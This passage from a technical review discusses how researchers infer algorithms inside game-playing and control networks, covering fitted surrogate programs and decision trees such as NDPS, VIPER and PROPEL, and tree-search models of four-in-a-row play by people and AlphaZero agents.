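A network of fixed depth can also handle longer procedures than its number of layers suggests, because one layer can cover several steps of the obvious program. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, studied networks that decide whether a path links two points in a graph. The obvious program walks from neighbour to neighbour. Their simplified transformer can instead join three stretches of path it has already found, so each layer triples the distance covered. With L layers it can handle paths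 of up to 3^L steps, which is 9 for two layers and 27 for three. Trained networks of both sizes gave reliable answers only for pairs of points within those distances. For more standard transformers, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, calculated that 32 layers are enough for any graph with up to 128 points, and 80 layers for graphs with up to 2.1 billion.

However, a network that could represent an algorithm may not learn it. Ye and colleagues trained ordinary two-layer transformers on random graphs with 20 points. The networks correctly judged whether every pair of points was connected in almost all new graphs of the same kind, but in almost none that consisted of two separate ten-point chains, where the longest path is only 9 steps. Their analysis of the simplified network suggests that training on graphs with paths too long for the network favours a heuristic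 that calls two points connected if both have many neighbours. When Ye and colleagues removed such graphs from the training data, the networks learned the algorithm. Chess positions that require more look-ahead than a network can manage might similarly lead it to learn heuristics, but the proof covers only graph connectivity.

### Short programs that look like many local rules

Unrolling also makes a short program hard to recognize. In Othello, a player may place a disc on an empty square if a straight line from that square runs through one or more opposing discs to one of the player's own. Written out for every square, direction and distance, this rule becomes 1,036 separate patterns. A programmer would write it as a few nested loops, but a processor running them would perform one local check after another. Parallel hardware would perform all the checks at once, so there would be no order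 from which to infer the loops. A researcher who found these checks in a network might think it had learned many unrelated rules. People discussing OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained to predict legal Othello moves, raised this possibility in response to evidence that it relies on many local rules.

In complexity theory, a circuit accepts inputs of only one size, so solving a task at every size takes a family of circuits, which might have nothing in common. Merrill and Sabharwal call a family uniform if a program with very little memory can write out the circuit for each size. By analogy, a thousand local checks amount to one algorithm if a short program can generate them.

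Recovering that short program doesn't always improve prediction. If a network contains all 1,036 checks and they all work, the one-sentence rule and the full list give the same answer for every board.

The rule becomes useful when the researcher's list is incomplete. Suppose she has found 900 of the checks. Only the rule predicts that the other 136 exist and specifies the squares they involve. Finding them would be good evidence that one rule generates the whole set. If she finds that the network lacks 40 of them, perhaps because those patterns were rare in training, the list is the better account, since the rule would predict correct answers where the network makes mistakes.

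It also matters which short program a researcher recovers. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) trained transformers to track the states of 19 simple machines that each update their state one input at a time. One machine tracks whether a string has contained an odd number of ones so far. The obvious program for this flips a bit whenever it reads a one. The strings had 100 digits and the networks had at most 16 layers, so the networks couldn't work through them digit by digit. The best of 20 training runs still reached over 99% accuracy on new strings for every machine.

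On the odd-or-even task, the transformer's accuracy fell when a string had an unusual number of ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network adds up the ones in parallel and then converts the total to odd or even, but has learned this conversion only for totals that were common in training. The counting program and the bit-flipping program are both short, but only the counting program predicts these failures. Recurrent networks, which do read one digit at a time, had none.

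### Imitating a search without running it

*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, an online study of the Go program Leela Zero, raises the question of whether a network that learns to match a tree search, as AlphaZero's does, has to search internally. The training objective doesn't require it, because it scores only the network's outputs, and any internal process that produces the same outputs scores equally well. A child who has memorized 7 × 8 = 56 can give the answer without adding eight sevens. Similarly, tree search may find over thousands of training games that a certain knight check usually wins the queen, and the network can learn to recognize the arrangement of pieces without doing the search itself.

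A single pass through a 15-layer network couldn't copy the outer search step by step. A search with 400 simulations runs the network up to 400 times, for a total of up to 6,000 layers, many of them in sequence.

But the objective also rewards look-ahead where pattern recognition fails. A combination may work in only one of two nearly identical positions, and a network that checks the combination will match the tree search better than one that relies on resemblance. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought that a straightforward network trained to play chess well, with no outer search, would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. Some networks now play at master strength in one pass, so researchers can examine their internal computations.

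### Predictions that an experiment could check

| Argument | Expected result if the argument is right |
|---|---|
| Training favours short programs | More search in networks that have less capacity, reuse their weights or train on more varied tasks |
| Search costs too much time | Choices that follow features of the present position even when a later move makes them wrong |
| The evaluation has no short statement | A search procedure that predicts well with the network's own value estimates, but much worse with a short formula in their place |
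| Depth limits look-ahead | Failures beyond a certain length of line, with a limit that rises with the number of layers |
| A short program generates the local rules | Local rules that turn up where the program predicts them, including for rare patterns |
| Imitation doesn't require search | Strong play from some networks in which changing the stored information about later moves has no effect on the choice |

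Measuring playing strength and agreement on ordinary positions can't show which of these arguments are right, because both measures could be high under any of them. Several arguments could also be true of the same network, which might look a few moves ahead and judge the resulting positions with an evaluation that nobody can state briefly.

A failure to find search is harder to interpret than a success. *Searching for Search* warns that researchers often test something narrower than the hypothesis they care about. For example, they may test whether a linear probe can read candidate moves from the network. If the probe fails, the network might still represent the moves in another form, or it might not be comparing moves at all. A chess player can start with the opponent's threats, since having to answer a serious one rules out most moves at once, and a network could do the same.

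*Searching for Searching for Search*, a later essay, recommends looking for the separate steps of a search, such as generating, pruning, evaluating and comparing options. It argues that these steps may be easier to identify than the whole search, because a forward pass can only approximate a long search with a series of heuristics. To test for pruning, for instance, a researcher could find a candidate move that the early layers represent and the later layers don't, restore its representation by patching, and check whether the network's probability for that move rises.

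## Programs and decision trees fitted to a network's actions

One way to get a short procedure is to ignore the network's internals and search for a program that copies its actions. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) calls such a copy a surrogate model and lists 17 works that build decision trees for this purpose and five that build programs. The best-known examples copy networks that drive simulated cars, balance poles or play Pong. These networks learned by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by points, called rewards, that the task awards.

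A researcher runs the network on its task and records each situation together with the action the network chose. She then picks a restricted language, such as trees of yes-no questions or a small set of formulas, and searches it for the procedure that best matches the recorded actions. The restriction keeps the result readable and makes the search feasible.

### Situations that only the copy reaches

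The record contains only situations that the network itself reached. If the network always keeps a car near the middle of the road, a program can match every recorded action without having a useful rule for steering near walls. When the program drives, small steering errors move the car towards the edge, where the record has no examples, and the errors grow.

Ross and colleagues published the standard remedy, DAgger (dataset aggregation), in 2011. The researcher lets the program choose the actions, runs the network on every situation the program reaches, adds the network's actions to the record, and fits a new program to all of it. After several rounds, the record includes the network's actions in the situations that the fitted programs reach.

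In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) tested their method without the added situations. They searched for up to twelve hours for programs that could drive in TORCS, a car-racing simulator, and found none that could finish a lap on either of two tracks.

The extra situations are necessary when the program has to run for many steps, for example to predict where the car will be after a minute of driving. A program used only to predict the network's next action in games the network itself plays can be fitted without them, because it never has to act.

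### A program for driving

Verma and colleagues called their method neurally directed program search (NDPS). A person first writes a sketch, a grammar that limits the programs the search can try. For TORCS, the sketch allowed if-then-else conditions on sensor readings, with a PID controller in each branch. A PID controller is a standard engineering formula that moves a quantity towards a target by combining the present error, the sum of recent errors and the latest change.

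The search records the network driving one lap, generates a pool of programs that imitate it, and starts from the one that earns the most reward. Each round then has three steps:

1. Drive a lap with the current program, and add the situations it reached to the record with the network's actions for them.
2. List programs with a similar structure, shorter ones first.
3. Tune the constants in each to bring its outputs close to the network's, and keep the closest program.

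The search stops when the reward no longer rises. NDPS measures the distance between the program's output and the network's instead of counting matches, because steering and acceleration are continuous.

On Aalborg, the harder of the two tracks, NDPS found the following program for acceleration, rewritten here in plain words:

```
1  if the car is within 0.001 of the centre line:
2      target = 0.44
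3  otherwise:
4      target = 0.40
5  acceleration = 3.97 × (target − engine speed)
6               + 0.01 × (sum of the last five gaps between target and engine speed)
7               + 48.79 × (previous engine speed − present engine speed)
```

Lines 1 to 4 set a slightly higher target for engine speed when the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track. Positions run from −1 at one edge to 1 at the other, so this band covers a thousandth of the width and the car probably spends little time in it. Line 5 accelerates harder the further engine speed is below the target. Line 6 adds a little acceleration if engine speed has been too low for several readings. Line 7 reduces acceleration when engine speed is rising, which prevents large swings.

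With these constants, line 7 often matters most. If engine speed has just risen from 0.37 to 0.38 and the target is 0.40, line 5 contributes about +0.08 and line 7 about −0.49, so the program eases off although the engine is still below its target.

The program uses only present and past readings from two of the 29 sensors. It is a heuristic in the sense used so far, with no look-ahead and no candidate actions to compare. The matching program for steering has no conditions.

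| | Network | NDPS program |
|---|---|---|
| Lap time, easier track | 54.27 s | 61.56 s |
| Lap time, Aalborg | 109.66 s | 158.87 s |
| Spread of steering actions, easier track | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| Spread of steering actions, Aalborg | 0.90 | 0.25 |

The spread is the standard deviation of the steering actions over a race. The program steers far more gently than the network, so it can't be matching the network's steering closely. Verma and colleagues present the smoother steering and two other differences as advantages. When the two sensors that the program uses failed half the time, the network crashed after 21 metres on the easier track and the program after 1,976. On four new tracks, the network always crashed and the program always finished. A faithful copy would have crashed where the network did, so the program's better driving is also evidence that it doesn't copy the network closely.

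Imitating the network still helped the search find a program that drives. Without the network, the search found a program that took 127.09 seconds to lap the easier track, but none that could finish Aalborg. Verma and colleagues report the final program's lap times and rewards, which don't measure how well it predicts the network's actions.

### Trees weighted by the cost of a mistake

NDPS treats a given distance from the network's action as equally bad in every situation. But in Pong, it hardly matters where the paddle goes while the ball is flying away, while one wrong move just before the ball arrives loses the point. VIPER, a method that fits decision trees, takes this difference into account. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama presented it in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). They wanted policies whose safety a computer could prove, which is much easier for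 a tree than for a network.

VIPER uses Q-values. Q(s, a) estimates the total future reward from taking action a in situation s and following the network afterwards, and V(s) is the same estimate for the network's own action. Each situation gets the weight

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a),

which is the cost of the worst possible mistake there. Suppose the network's action is worth 20. If the worst action is worth 19.9, the weight is 0.1, and if it is worth 15, the weight is 5. VIPER collects situations as DAgger does, but then draws a new sample in which the second situation is 50 times as likely to appear as the first. It fits a tree to this sample, repeats the process for many rounds and keeps the best tree.

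In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, VIPER needed much smaller trees than DAgger:

| Score reached | Nodes in the smallest VIPER tree | Nodes in the smallest DAgger tree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees fall short of the best trade-off between size and performance. Some are also far too large to count as short procedures. VIPER's tree for controlling a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes and earned a reward of 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189.

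The weighting favours reward over fidelity, and Bastani and colleagues give an example in which the two conflict. In a rough version with numbers added, a network starts in the middle of a corridor, walks left, and just before the end takes a door to a prize of 30. The policy "always go left" matches the network in every room except the one with the door, but it walks past the door and earns nothing. "Always go right" disagrees with the network in every room except the last, where it finds a prize of 29.5. Counting matching actions favours "always go left", which is the better choice for predicting the network, but the loss behind VIPER favours "always go right".

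A decision tree can earn the same reward as the network it was fitted to and still act differently. In a simplified version of Pong, both the network and a tree of 31 nodes earned the maximum reward. An automatic checker found starting positions, with the ball near the edge of the screen, from which the tree moves the paddle back and forth and may miss the ball. The network didn't fail from those positions. Bastani and colleagues repaired the tree by adding a question at the top, which improved its play but didn't establish that it matched the network elsewhere.

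In full Pong, the network takes images as input, while the tree takes seven numbers, such as the ball's position and speed. The tree therefore can't describe how the network gets from pixels to a move.

### The representation gap

Sometimes no program in the chosen language matches the network well. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, call this inability to represent the teacher's policy the representation gap. A poor match can also come from a search that missed the best program:

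misses of the program found = misses of the best program in the language + extra misses due to the search.

Only the first term on the right is the representation gap. It is hard to measure because doing so requires knowing the best program in the whole language.

Suppose a network moves left whenever reading a is larger than reading b, and each reading has ten levels. An ordinary decision tree checks one reading at a time and needs 18 checks to reproduce this rule exactly, so a tree limited to five checks will get some cases wrong. A tree that can compare the two readings directly needs only one check.

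A researcher can therefore narrow the gap by enlarging the language. INTERPRETER, the method in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), does this by giving the tree-fitting algorithm extra inputs built from pairs of the original ones. Otherwise, like VIPER, it runs the latest tree, labels the situations with the network's actions, weights them and fits another tree. Each situation's weight is the average Q-value of the available actions minus the lowest Q-value. If the network has no Q-values, or its actions are continuous, all situations get equal weight. INTERPRETER then tests all the trees on the task and converts the best one into a program. Because it selects by performance, as NDPS does, the chosen tree may not be the one that agrees most with the network.

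The gap also affects performance. As *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out, a tree policy performs poorly when a tree can't approximate the expert well. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, responded by changing the network instead of the language. Their method, PROPEL, starts with a simple program π and trains a network f to correct it. The combined policy's action is

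h(s) = π(s) + λf(s),

where λ is a small number that limits the correction. PROPEL then fits a new program to h in the manner of DAgger, puts it in place of π, and trains a new correction. Since the network only adjusts a program, the combined policy should stay close to something that the language can express.

Verma and colleagues compared the methods on five TORCS tracks, with 25 runs of each. The table gives median lap times in seconds for three of the tracks. "Crashed" means that more than half of the runs failed to complete a lap.

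| | G-Track | Aalborg | Ruudskogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 78.82 | 101.06 | crashed |
| NDPS | 108.25 | 163.25 | crashed |
| PROPEL with programs | 93.67 | 147.28 | 124.58 |
| VIPER | 83.60 | 110.57 | crashed |
| PROPEL with trees | 78.33 | 109.83 | 118.80 |

On every track, NDPS and VIPER crashed in the same share of runs as the network they copied, from 24% on G-Track to 92% on the hardest track. Presumably a copy can't finish a track that the original network never learned to finish. PROPEL crashed less often, partly because it started from a slow hand-written controller that never crashed. When Verma and colleagues started PROPEL from a trained network instead, it also failed on several tracks.

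PROPEL's programs drive better than those of NDPS, but they are less suitable as explanations of a trained network. PROPEL adjusts the network to suit the program in every round, so no independently trained network is left to explain. A close match between the final program and the final combined policy would mostly result from how PROPEL built them.

### Formulas for evolved creatures

Wang and colleagues, who found the short formula for a grass-eating creature, are unusual in using agreement with the network as their main measure. To try to avoid searching the formula language from scratch for each network, they generated 450,100 random formulas, ran each on random inputs, and trained a transformer to produce the formula from 64 inputs and the resulting actions. The training data included no evolved creatures.

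The researchers selected 243 creatures from the 5.6 million that lived in 1,024 simulations. They recorded each creature's choices on 1,024 random inputs, using half to find a formula and half to test it. On average, the transformer's formulas predicted the test choices better than those from a genetic algorithm, which improves formulas by mutation and selection. This held even when the genetic algorithm had 45 minutes per creature and the transformer took 0.63 seconds. Some of the genetic algorithm's misses therefore came from its search, not from a limit on what the formulas could represent.

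The selection of creatures probably made the task easier. Wang and colleagues kept only those that had lived for at least 105 time steps and had made the choice with the best energy gain at least 75% of the time. A creature that passes this filter already roughly follows the rule "go where the grass is", which is short in their language. The 99% match was for one creature in a preliminary experiment, so it shows that such a match is possible but not how typical it is. The random test inputs also leave out the situations a creature would get into if a formula controlled it.

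### Why programs did better on new tracks

Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the NDPS programs succeeded on new tracks because they drove more slowly. This would be a simpler explanation than the idea that a short program captures the essence of a skill and leaves out the network's bad habits. The researchers retrained networks with a reward that gave half as much credit for speed along the track.

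Thirteen of 30 networks trained on the easier track learned to finish it. Of those 13, 76% finished one new track and 69% finished the other, although the original networks had crashed on both. Only four of 15 networks trained on Aalborg learned to finish it, but all four also finished both new tracks, and their average laps were faster than the program's (2:46 against 3:19 on one track).

The networks' inputs also affected how well they generalised. In Karel, a grid world where an agent moves around and handles markers, networks given the whole grid did well on several small grids but scored almost nothing on grids of 100 by 100. Networks given only the sparse information available to the programs, plus their own last action, scored a perfect 1.00 on four of five tasks at the larger size and 0.04 on the fifth. Rajabpour and colleagues still expect programs to generalise better on some problems,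 and they recommend benchmarks that require structures such as a stack, which are hard for networks to learn.

These results weaken the case that programs generalise better because they are programs. They don't show that NDPS's programs are faithful to the network they copied, because the cautious network is a different one. If a program finishes a track where the network it copied crashes, it no longer predicts that network's actions on that track.

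### Two rules for balancing a pole

A high score says even less about the network when a task has many short solutions. One common test is to keep a pole upright on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. VIPER found a tree with a single question that earned the maximum reward on a version of this task. NDPS found another one-question program:

push left if (sum of recent cart positions) − (speed of the pole) > 0, otherwise push right.

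Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *DiPRL*, learned a program directly from reward, without a network to imitate:

push left if −0.16 − 0.31x − 2.1v − 6.6θ − 2.3ω > 0, otherwise push right.

Here x and v are the cart's position and speed, and θ and ω are the pole's angle and angular speed. Suppose the cart has been standing half a unit right of centre with the pole upright and still. The sum of recent positions is positive, so the NDPS rule pushes left. The formula from Hu and colleagues comes to −0.315, so their rule pushes right.

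The second rule controls the pole better, earning the maximum score, while NDPS programs averaged 143 or 183 out of 200, depending on how the search set their constants. But a network that balances the pole could behave like either rule or neither. We can't tell which from its score, though its actions in a few positions like the one above could rule out at least one of them.

If one of these one-line rules matched the large network's action in every position tested, that would be a real finding, and a researcher could check the rule on new positions. But it wouldn't show that the network computes the weighted sum in the formula. Testing that would take probes and patching, which none of these fitting methods use.

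### Rules for what to inspect and when to stop

The programs above compute an action directly from readings and include no rejected options. They therefore can't describe how a network chooses or discards candidates, even if they predict its choices perfectly.

AI-Interpret, which Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder published in 2021, comes closer. Saulières lists it among the methods that build a decision tree as a surrogate. AI-Interpret and its successor work on learned planning policies, whose actions are planning steps. At each step, the policy either inspects another option or stops and decides. Both methods turn such a policy into written instructions on which options to inspect and when to stop.

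A made-up example for a traveller choosing a route is: "Check the destinations before the roads. Stop as soon as you find a destination worth at least 40. If a destination is worth less than 10, ignore the roads that lead to it." The first sentence selects candidates, the second ends the search and the third prunes. A researcher can test each part separately by comparing it with the record of what the policy inspected. Instructions to check the roads first might lead to the same final route, but they would match that record less closely.

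This works because every inspection is an observable action that the researcher can log. To write such instructions for a chess network's forward pass, researchers would first have to find out which activations, if any, correspond to inspecting a move.

### Whether people can predict the network

*Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (Krishnan, Potts and colleagues, 2026) adopts a definition of interpretability whose ultimate aim is that people can predict a model's behaviour. A simple test of whether a program meets that aim would be to give one group of people the program and another group only examples of the network's play, then ask both what the network will do in new situations.

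The work on NDPS doesn't include a test like this. Verma and colleagues say that experiments can't easily demonstrate interpretability, and rely on their programs being compact and readable. Bastani and colleagues checked their trees with automatic provers instead of human readers. Wang and colleagues argue that their formulas are easier to follow than even a tree with five questions, but they support this with one example and no experiment on readers. Krishnan and colleagues say researchers have paid considerably less attention to whether players understand learned strategies than to methods for learning them, and leave the question to future work.

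Krishnan and colleagues fitted logical rules to 1,297 chess moves by human beginners, not by a network. A rule in this format might be to move a piece to a square from which it attacks two enemy pieces. The researchers used Stockfish to measure the distance between moves, and found that the rules came closer to the beginners' moves than random play did. A further difficulty is that each rule applies only in some positions, so they also report its coverage, the share of positions in which it gives a move. A person relying on one rule could predict nothing in the remaining positions.

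## Tree-search models fitted to the moves of AlphaZero agents

A procedure fitted to a player's moves can include candidate moves and pruning if the language it is written in can express a search. The most developed example comes from psychology. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) uses a tree-search model to explain how people play four-in-a-row. Wei Ji Ma's laboratory at New York University, where the model originated, has since trained AlphaZero agents on the same game.

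### The game and the scoring rule

Two players take turns placing pieces on any empty square of a board with 4 rows and 9 columns. The first to get four in a row horizontally, vertically or diagonally wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions, so nobody can play it from memory, but a computer can work out the correct result for almost every position that comes up in human games.

The model scores a position s with a weighted sum:

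V(s) = w₀ · centre(s) + c_black Σᵢ wᵢ fᵢ(s, black) − c_white Σᵢ wᵢ fᵢ(s, white) + noise.

High values favour black. The centre term adds 1/distance from the middle of the board for each black piece and subtracts the same for each white piece. Each fᵢ is 1 if a player has a certain pattern in a certain place and 0 otherwise. The four kinds of pattern are two adjacent pieces, two pieces with a gap, three in a row and four in a row. The unfinished patterns count only if the squares needed to complete them are empty. The weight depends on the kind of pattern, not on where it is.

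The multiplier c is a constant C for the player to move and 1 for the opponent, because the player to move can win immediately from three in a row, while the opponent's three can still be blocked. The noise is a new random number, with mean 0 and variance 1, drawn each time the model scores a position.

### The search

To choose a move, the model follows these steps:

1. With probability λ, play a random move and skip the rest.
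2. Go through every pattern at every location and ignore it with probability δ until the move is made.
3. Start at the current position and follow the moves that look best for each side, by present estimates, to the end of the tree built so far.
4. Add every legal move from there and score the resulting positions. Drop each move that scores worse than the best one by more than θ.
5. Update the values back up the tree, taking the highest value where black moves and the lowest where white moves.
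6. Stop with probability γ, or if the result of the game is now certain. Otherwise return to step 3.
7. Play the move with the highest value (the lowest for white).

Step 3 makes this a best-first search. It keeps working on the line that currently looks best and switches to another when that line turns out badly, so it searches some lines much deeper than others. If the result never becomes certain, the search runs for an average of 1/γ rounds, or 50 rounds when γ is 0.02.

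Step 4 applies the pruning rule from the three-move example at every position that the search expands. The model prunes before it checks whether a move has won the game. Normally it keeps a winning move because four in a row has a large weight. But if step 2 has removed that pattern at that location, the move doesn't get that weight and the model may prune it. Van Opheusden and colleagues included this on purpose, because people sometimes miss immediate wins.

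### Fitting ten numbers

The model's ten adjustable numbers are the five weights, C, θ, γ, δ and λ. Van Opheusden and colleagues fixed the size of the noise and measured everything else relative to it. Doubling the noise, the weights and the threshold together would not change the model's choices, so no record of moves could determine all three.

They looked for the ten numbers that make a player's actual moves most probable. Calculating that probability exactly would mean adding up every combination of ignored patterns, noise values and stopping times, which is infeasible. They estimated it by simulation instead, with a method called inverse binomial sampling. The computer runs the model on a position again and again until it plays the move that the person played. If this takes K attempts, the estimated log-probability of the move is

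−(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(K − 1)),

or 0 if the first attempt matches. A match on the fourth attempt gives about −1.83. A single estimate is very noisy, but the average over many repetitions is exactly right. A search algorithm that can cope without slopes then adjusts the ten numbers. Fitting one person took about an hour on 20 processor cores.

In the first experiment, 40 people played one another without a time limit and made about 137 moves each. The researchers fitted the model to four fifths of each person's moves and tested it on the rest. It predicted 40.8% of the test moves, far more than random guessing among the empty squares would.

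They also tried 22 alternative models, some with a part removed. Three parts were essential for predicting people's choices: the scoring of patterns, the tree search and the overlooking of patterns. Pruning was not among them, though the alternatives included a model that never prunes and one that keeps a fixed number of moves at each position. The evidence that people search is therefore stronger than the evidence for this particular rule for discarding moves.

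### Evidence from outside the moves

Van Opheusden and colleagues also tested the model on data they hadn't used to fit it. They tracked the eyes of ten players and found an average correlation of 0.54 between where each player looked and the squares the fitted model visited in its search. In most positions where only a model with overlooking could account for the player's move, the player had never looked at the square that would have won or blocked. The model also predicted how long people took to move, though less well, with an average correlation of 0.35.

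The researchers reduced the ten numbers to three measures: planning depth, the rate of overlooking (δ), and heuristic quality. Planning depth is the length of the line the model considers best when it stops, averaged over many simulated moves in 5,482 positions. Heuristic quality is the correlation between the scoring rule's values and the true results of the positions under perfect play.

Thirty people then played over five sessions and gained about 90 Elo points. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of these to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. Heuristic quality fell slightly, which lowered their rating by about 7 points. In a separate experiment, fitted depth rose when people had more time per move, as it should if it measures how much they calculate. The extra time didn't improve their play, though, and the fits suggest that they overlooked more patterns at the longest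 time limit.

### A network as a ceiling

Kuperwajs and colleagues compared the tree-search model with their prediction networks to find out how much the model misses, using 10.9 million human games from a mobile app. They were trying to explain how people play rather than how the networks work.

They trained 25 networks, with 5 to 80 hidden layers, and used the best one as the upper bound. For a fair comparison, they fitted a single set of ten parameters to the whole population.

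| | Moves predicted | Average negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristic search model | 34.88% | 2.17 |
| Largest network | 41.71% | 1.87 |

If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the gap of 0.30 means that the network typically gave the player's actual move a probability about 35% higher than the model did. The 40.8% from the laboratory can't be compared with the network's figure, although it looks almost as good, because it comes from different players with a separate fit for each.

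The researchers also used the network to find the model's mistakes. In 2.7 million positions, the model preferred a different move from the one the person played. Many of these differences were human slips, such as missing an immediate win, which no model could predict. The researchers couldn't average the slips out because most positions after the opening occurred only once. Instead, they compared the model with the network, sorted the positions by the KL divergence between their move probabilities, and examined those with the largest divergence by hand.

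This led them to try three additions, each on top of the last:

- a preference for the corners on the first move, which has no strategic purpose but which many app users have
- an extra weight for immediate threats by the opponent
- "phantom" patterns, such as three in a row at the edge of the board with no room for a fourth

The second addition helped most. The original model often attacked elsewhere instead of blocking a threat, which people usually didn't do. A blocking move may create no patterns for the player who makes it, so it scored badly, and the pruning rule dropped it before the search reached the consequences of not blocking. The extra weight raised the move's score enough to keep it from being pruned. The phantom patterns corrected the predictions for the positions that had inspired them but made predictions slightly worse overall.

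The first two additions improved the short model's log-likelihood by 0.031, about a tenth of the gap between it and the network. The short model therefore still did not capture most of what the network had learned about people's choices, even after researchers had searched for what was missing.

The method would be easier to use on a policy network because a researcher can read its probabilities directly. She could sort positions by the divergence between the short model and the network, then look for mistakes of the same kind.

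### What changes when the player is an AlphaZero agent

Zheng, Lin, Topping and Ma applied this framework to AlphaZero agents in 2022, and other researchers have applied the model to language models. In principle, an agent can replace the person. A researcher records the agent's moves at several stages of training, fits the model's ten parameters at each stage, and tracks planning depth and heuristic quality as the agent improves. But several of the fitted parameters mean something different for an agent than for a person.

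In a person, the rate of overlooking, δ, stands for lapses of attention, and the eye movements support that interpretation. A network that always plays its most probable move has no such lapses, and it plays the same move whenever it sees the same position. If the fitted δ is still 0.2, the randomness is making up for something missing from the tree-search model, perhaps a pattern that the network uses.

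How to interpret a fitted planning depth depends on whether the moves come from the network alone or from the network with Monte Carlo tree search. With tree search, some of the depth comes from the outer program, which can log how far ahead it searched, so that depth doesn't have to be inferred. Comparing the logged depth with the fitted depth would be a good test of the method, and it can't be done with people. Without tree search, a fitted depth of five means only that the network moves like a player who looks five moves ahead.

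A researcher can measure heuristic quality without fitting a model, by correlating the value the network outputs for each position with the true result. If this correlation differs greatly from the quality of the fitted weighted sum, the sum is a poor substitute for the network's own evaluation, however well the whole model predicts the network's moves.

The pruning rule also only approximates the tree search. The model discards a move permanently, whereas Monte Carlo tree search gives it little or no further search but may return to it if the other moves turn out worse than expected. This can look like pruning when there are few simulations, but with more the search may return to the move, so a threshold fitted at one number of simulations may be wrong at another.

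### Strong agents that fail puzzles

*Limitations In Planning Ability In AlphaZero* (Lin, Lake and Ma, 2024) examines the features and mistakes of agents trained on four-in-a-row, which gives some idea of what a tree-search model of their moves would have to reproduce. The agents learned from self-play alone, with 100 games per round of training. After each round, the new network replaced the old one only if it won more than half of the games between them.

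An agent here means the network together with Monte Carlo tree search. The eight best agents were rated on average 90 Elo points above the strongest human player, which corresponds to an expected score of about 63% against that player.

Lin and colleagues then gave the agents 92 puzzles in which the player to move could force a win within five moves by making a series of threats. The agents missed the forced win in 45% of the puzzles. They sometimes blocked the opponent's patterns when they should have been building their own threats, the opposite of the mistake that Kuperwajs and colleagues found in the model of human players.

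A later version for a workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, also titled *Limitations in Planning Ability in AlphaZero*, reports a failure rate of 93%. The two figures differ too much to be repeated measurements of the same thing, so the puzzles, the agents or the search settings presumably changed. Both versions find that agents can play very well and still miss many forced wins, but how often they miss them is uncertain.

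The number of simulations per move could matter a great deal. In chess, searching just eight positions corrected most of the mistakes of the altered Leela network described earlier. If the four-in-a-row agents had only a small search, a larger one might find many of the missed wins. The failure would then come from errors in the network's initial output that the search was too small to correct. Running the puzzles on the network alone, and then with larger and larger searches, would show how much each part contributes. Lin and colleagues give no human success rate for the 92 puzzles, so the 45% doesn't establish that people plan better than the agents.

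A strong player can still fail puzzles, because it can win whole games by avoiding mistakes and waiting for the opponent to make one, without finding a difficult forced win. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) also distinguishes strong play from perfect play. One of its test games is Connect Four, a relative of four-in-a-row where AlphaZero's moves can be checked against exact solutions.

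### Missing features and the gain from adding them

Lin and colleagues trained probes to detect the human model's patterns in the network's activations. The probes found three in a row in both an intermediate layer and the part of the network that computes the value, but they did not find two in a row. The researchers also broke down the activations from 14,907 positions into a few recurring components, without specifying in advance what to look for. This produced components for horizontal, vertical and diagonal lines.

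This partly fits the puzzle results. A player who notices threes but not twos will respond to existing threats but be slow to prepare new ones. However, a failed probe is only weak evidence that the network lacks such a feature.

The researchers then added a value function based on the human model to the network's policy and value outputs. It included the two kinds of two-in-a-row pattern. The share of solved puzzles improved by 13% in the first version of the study and by 15% in the workshop version. Whether these are percentage points or relative gains makes a large difference:

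| | Solved before | Solved after, if percentage points | Solved after, if relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 55% | 68% | 62% |
| Workshop version | 7% | 22% | 8% |

Even on the more generous reading, the agents in the workshop version would fail more than three quarters of the puzzles. Missing features can't be the whole explanation unless the added function was a poor way to supply them.

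The gain also doesn't prove that the network lacked those features, because any sensible second evaluation of a position might help the search. A better test would add a function of similar size built only from features that the network already has, such as three in a row. If that helped just as much, the gain would not be specific to the two-in-a-row patterns.

A faithful short model of the original agent should miss the same wins that the agent misses. One candidate is the heuristic search model with both two-in-a-row weights set to zero. It would predict that the agent blocks in positions where the full model builds threats. A researcher could compare these predictions with the agent's moves on each puzzle.

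### Why moves alone don't fix depth and pruning

Fitting a tree-search model to a player's moves produces values for search depth and pruning even if the player does not search. Different combinations of these values can also predict nearly the same moves.

Changing the threshold θ can have the same effect as changing the weights. Suppose a player faces a threat, the best attack scores 12, the block scores 4, and θ is 5. The model drops the block and loses. Raising θ to 9 or adding 4 points for blocking would lead it to the same move here, but the first change implies that the player considers many more candidates, and the second that the player sees the threat at a glance. Kuperwajs and colleagues chose the second explanation for people. To decide between the two, a researcher needs positions where a quiet move scores 4, blocks nothing and wins several moves later, because only a player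 with the higher threshold would find that move.

Early stopping and strict pruning can also offset each other in their effect on planning depth. Strict pruning leaves the search fewer lines to switch between, so it can go deeper in the same number of rounds. A player who stops early and prunes strictly may therefore have the same planning depth as one who searches longer and prunes less. Across the fits to people, depth depended mostly on the stopping probability (a correlation of −0.87) and only a little on the pruning threshold (−0.21). Planning depth thus mainly measures how long the model searches and gives little information about which moves it discards.

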